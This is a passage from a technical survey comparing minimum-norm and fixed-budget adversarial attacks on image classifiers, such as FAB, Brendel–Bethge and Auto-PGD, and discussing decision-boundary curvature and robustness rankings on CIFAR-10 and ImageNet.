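Every attack succeeded on all the images, except Boundary Projection on CIFAR-10, which succeeded on 97%. Boundary Projection's large lead over PGD on ImageNet comes mostly from how it handles rounding. Image files store whole-number pixel values, and Boundary Projection rounds to these at every step, so later steps can compensate for the rounding error. When Zhang and colleagues rounded only at the end, as they did for PGD, Boundary Projection's average perturbation length on ImageNet rose from 0.28 to 1.43, which is the fairer figure to compare with PGD's 1.85.

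### FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, an attack that replaces the decision boundary at each step with a flat approximation. FAB finds the points on this plane, within the pixel limits, that are nearest to the current image and to the original image. It moves towards a weighted average of the two points, which also lies on the plane, and goes slightly past it to make a change of prediction more likely. When the prediction changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and repeats the process.

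FAB treats the decision boundary as locally flat. This approximation is most reliable at the boundary point nearest to the current image, while the point nearest to the original image keeps the perturbation short. FAB works for L1, L2 and L∞ and has no step size to tune. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result, but can make the cross-entropy gradient that PGD uses vanish. Boundary Projection instead approaches the smallest perturbation by removing the part of an existing perturbation that is tangent to the boundary.

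The Brendel–Bethge attack, described in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), starts from the nearest image in the dataset that the network puts in a different class. It searches the line between this image and the original for the decision boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original. Each step solves a small optimisation problem to find the point closest to the original, subject to a limit on the step length, the pixel limits and a flat approximation of the boundary. The attack therefore never has to cross the region around a confidently classified image where the gradients may be tiny or misleading.

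The benefit of the Brendel–Bethge attack depended heavily on the network. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, its median L2 perturbation was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the corresponding medians were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75. The L∞ results varied similarly. With the same budget for both attacks, accuracy on a standard ImageNet network was 37.0% under the Brendel–Bethge attack and 51.0% under PGD, but on the robust CIFAR-10 network the figures were 57.0% and 57.1%. If the robust CIFAR-10 network's loss is close to linear, as earlier measurements suggest, attacks from either side of the decision boundary should find similar perturbations.

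### Comparisons with fixed-budget attacks

Fixed-budget attacks can also estimate ρ(x) if the attacker repeats them with different values of ε. Cinà and colleagues used this method to compare both kinds of attack on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The reference for each image was the shortest successful perturbation found by any attack, and an attack that always matched it would score 100%. The table shows the best scores on CIFAR-10. PDPGD (Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent) is another minimum-norm attack.

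| Norm | Best minimum-norm attack | Best fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| L∞ | PDPGD, 90.8% | Auto-PGD (targeted version), 97.6% |

On ImageNet, Auto-PGD was ahead by a point or less under both L1 and L∞. An attack designed to maximise the loss can therefore locate the decision boundary about as well as one designed to minimise the norm. The search over ε takes time, though, and under L2 on CIFAR-10 Auto-PGD ran in 709 seconds and DDN in 278. A perturbation that Auto-PGD finds at the smallest successful ε lies close to both the decision boundary and the boundary of the norm ball, because its norm is nearly ε and ε is only just large enough for the attack to succeed.

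Some of the differences came from the software. One library's version of Auto-PGD scored about 26% under L1, compared with 90.9% for the original, because it restarted five times by default and used up its passes before it could test smaller perturbation budgets. The Brendel–Bethge attack found adversarial examples for only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under L2. It should almost never fail, because it starts from an image that is already misclassified. The fault is probably in how the software finds that starting image.

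Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several minimum-norm attacks and compared them with AutoAttack. They chose the combination for each norm using 17 robust models and tested it on another 13. One attack in the combination is a version of Auto-PGD that, during the attack, shrinks the ball's radius after a success and enlarges it otherwise. The table shows the results with 12,000 passes per image.

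| Norm | Models where the combination did at least as well over all budgets | Same, at the usual ε | Average change in robust accuracy at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The results at the usual ε are the cleaner test, because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten values of ε per model and interpolated between them. AutoAttack needed not much more than 7,000 passes at most on these models. Under L2, a combination with only 4,000 passes was already at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models, so extra passes don't explain the L2 result. Under L∞, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the usual ε, which is consistent with Auto-PGD's strong results under that norm.

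### The shape of the decision boundary near images

Like Paiton and colleagues, Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. Sun's attack needs only the predicted class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. At each step, Sun fits a circle to the boundary in a two-dimensional slice and defines curvature as the current distance to the original image divided by the circle's radius. The figures below assume that Sun's published values are natural logarithms.

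For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at L2 distances between 1 and 2, the typical curvature was 0.53 for a standard model and between 0.04 and 0.19 for seven robust ones. On ImageNet, at distances between 30 and 40, it was about 26 for a standard model and between 1.2 and 2.2 for three robust ones. Boundaries were also flatter when the attacker accepted any wrong class, with curvature falling from 0.53 to 0.17 on the standard CIFAR-10 model.

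The ranking of standard and robust models is more reliable than the values. In a separate test on a standard CIFAR-10 model at the same distances, Sun's averages were between 4.4 and 6.0, roughly ten times the figure above. Sun also links lower curvature to higher robust accuracy among the robust models, but the most robust of the L2-trained models did not have the flattest boundary.

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimated the total extent of the decision boundary, which is a separate property from its curvature. They drew random points, used FGSM to test whether each lay within a very short distance of the boundary, and counted those that did. Convolutional networks with a smaller decision boundary classified more test images correctly, but the relationship was less consistent for fully connected networks.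 A successful FGSM step shows only that the boundary is no further away than ε, and a better attack might find a shorter perturbation.

The decision boundary around an image does not appear to be a single plane, even when it is nearly flat at the point closest to the image. If it were a plane, the shortest perturbation would be perpendicular to it, and any direction perpendicular to that perturbation would run parallel to the plane and never reach it. Yet for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. The directions led to several classes, so part of the explanation may be that boundaries with different classes lie on different sides of the image. Curvature could explain the rest.

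### What the distance adds to the norm ratio

The L2 budget of 0.5 common in fixed-budget attacks is far larger than necessary to fool a standard CIFAR-10 network. Paiton and colleagues found that perturbations of length 0.25 in the closest direction reduced accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%. At length 0.5, accuracy was zero even in the tenth perpendicular direction. The robust version of the same network kept 65.4% accuracy at length 0.5 in the closest direction and 87.2% in the tenth. PGD could end with a norm ratio of 1 on both networks, even though the decision boundary is within half the budget for nearly every image on the standard network and usually outside the ball on the robust one.

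A minimum-norm attack also gives a distance for each image, so one run can estimate robust accuracy at every ε. The choice of ε can change which model looks more robust. With an L2 budget of 0.5, Scionis and colleagues measured 70.3% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model trained only against L∞ attacks, and 58.9% for one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At larger budgets, the second model was more robust. Across the range of L2 budgets they tested with AutoAttack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.
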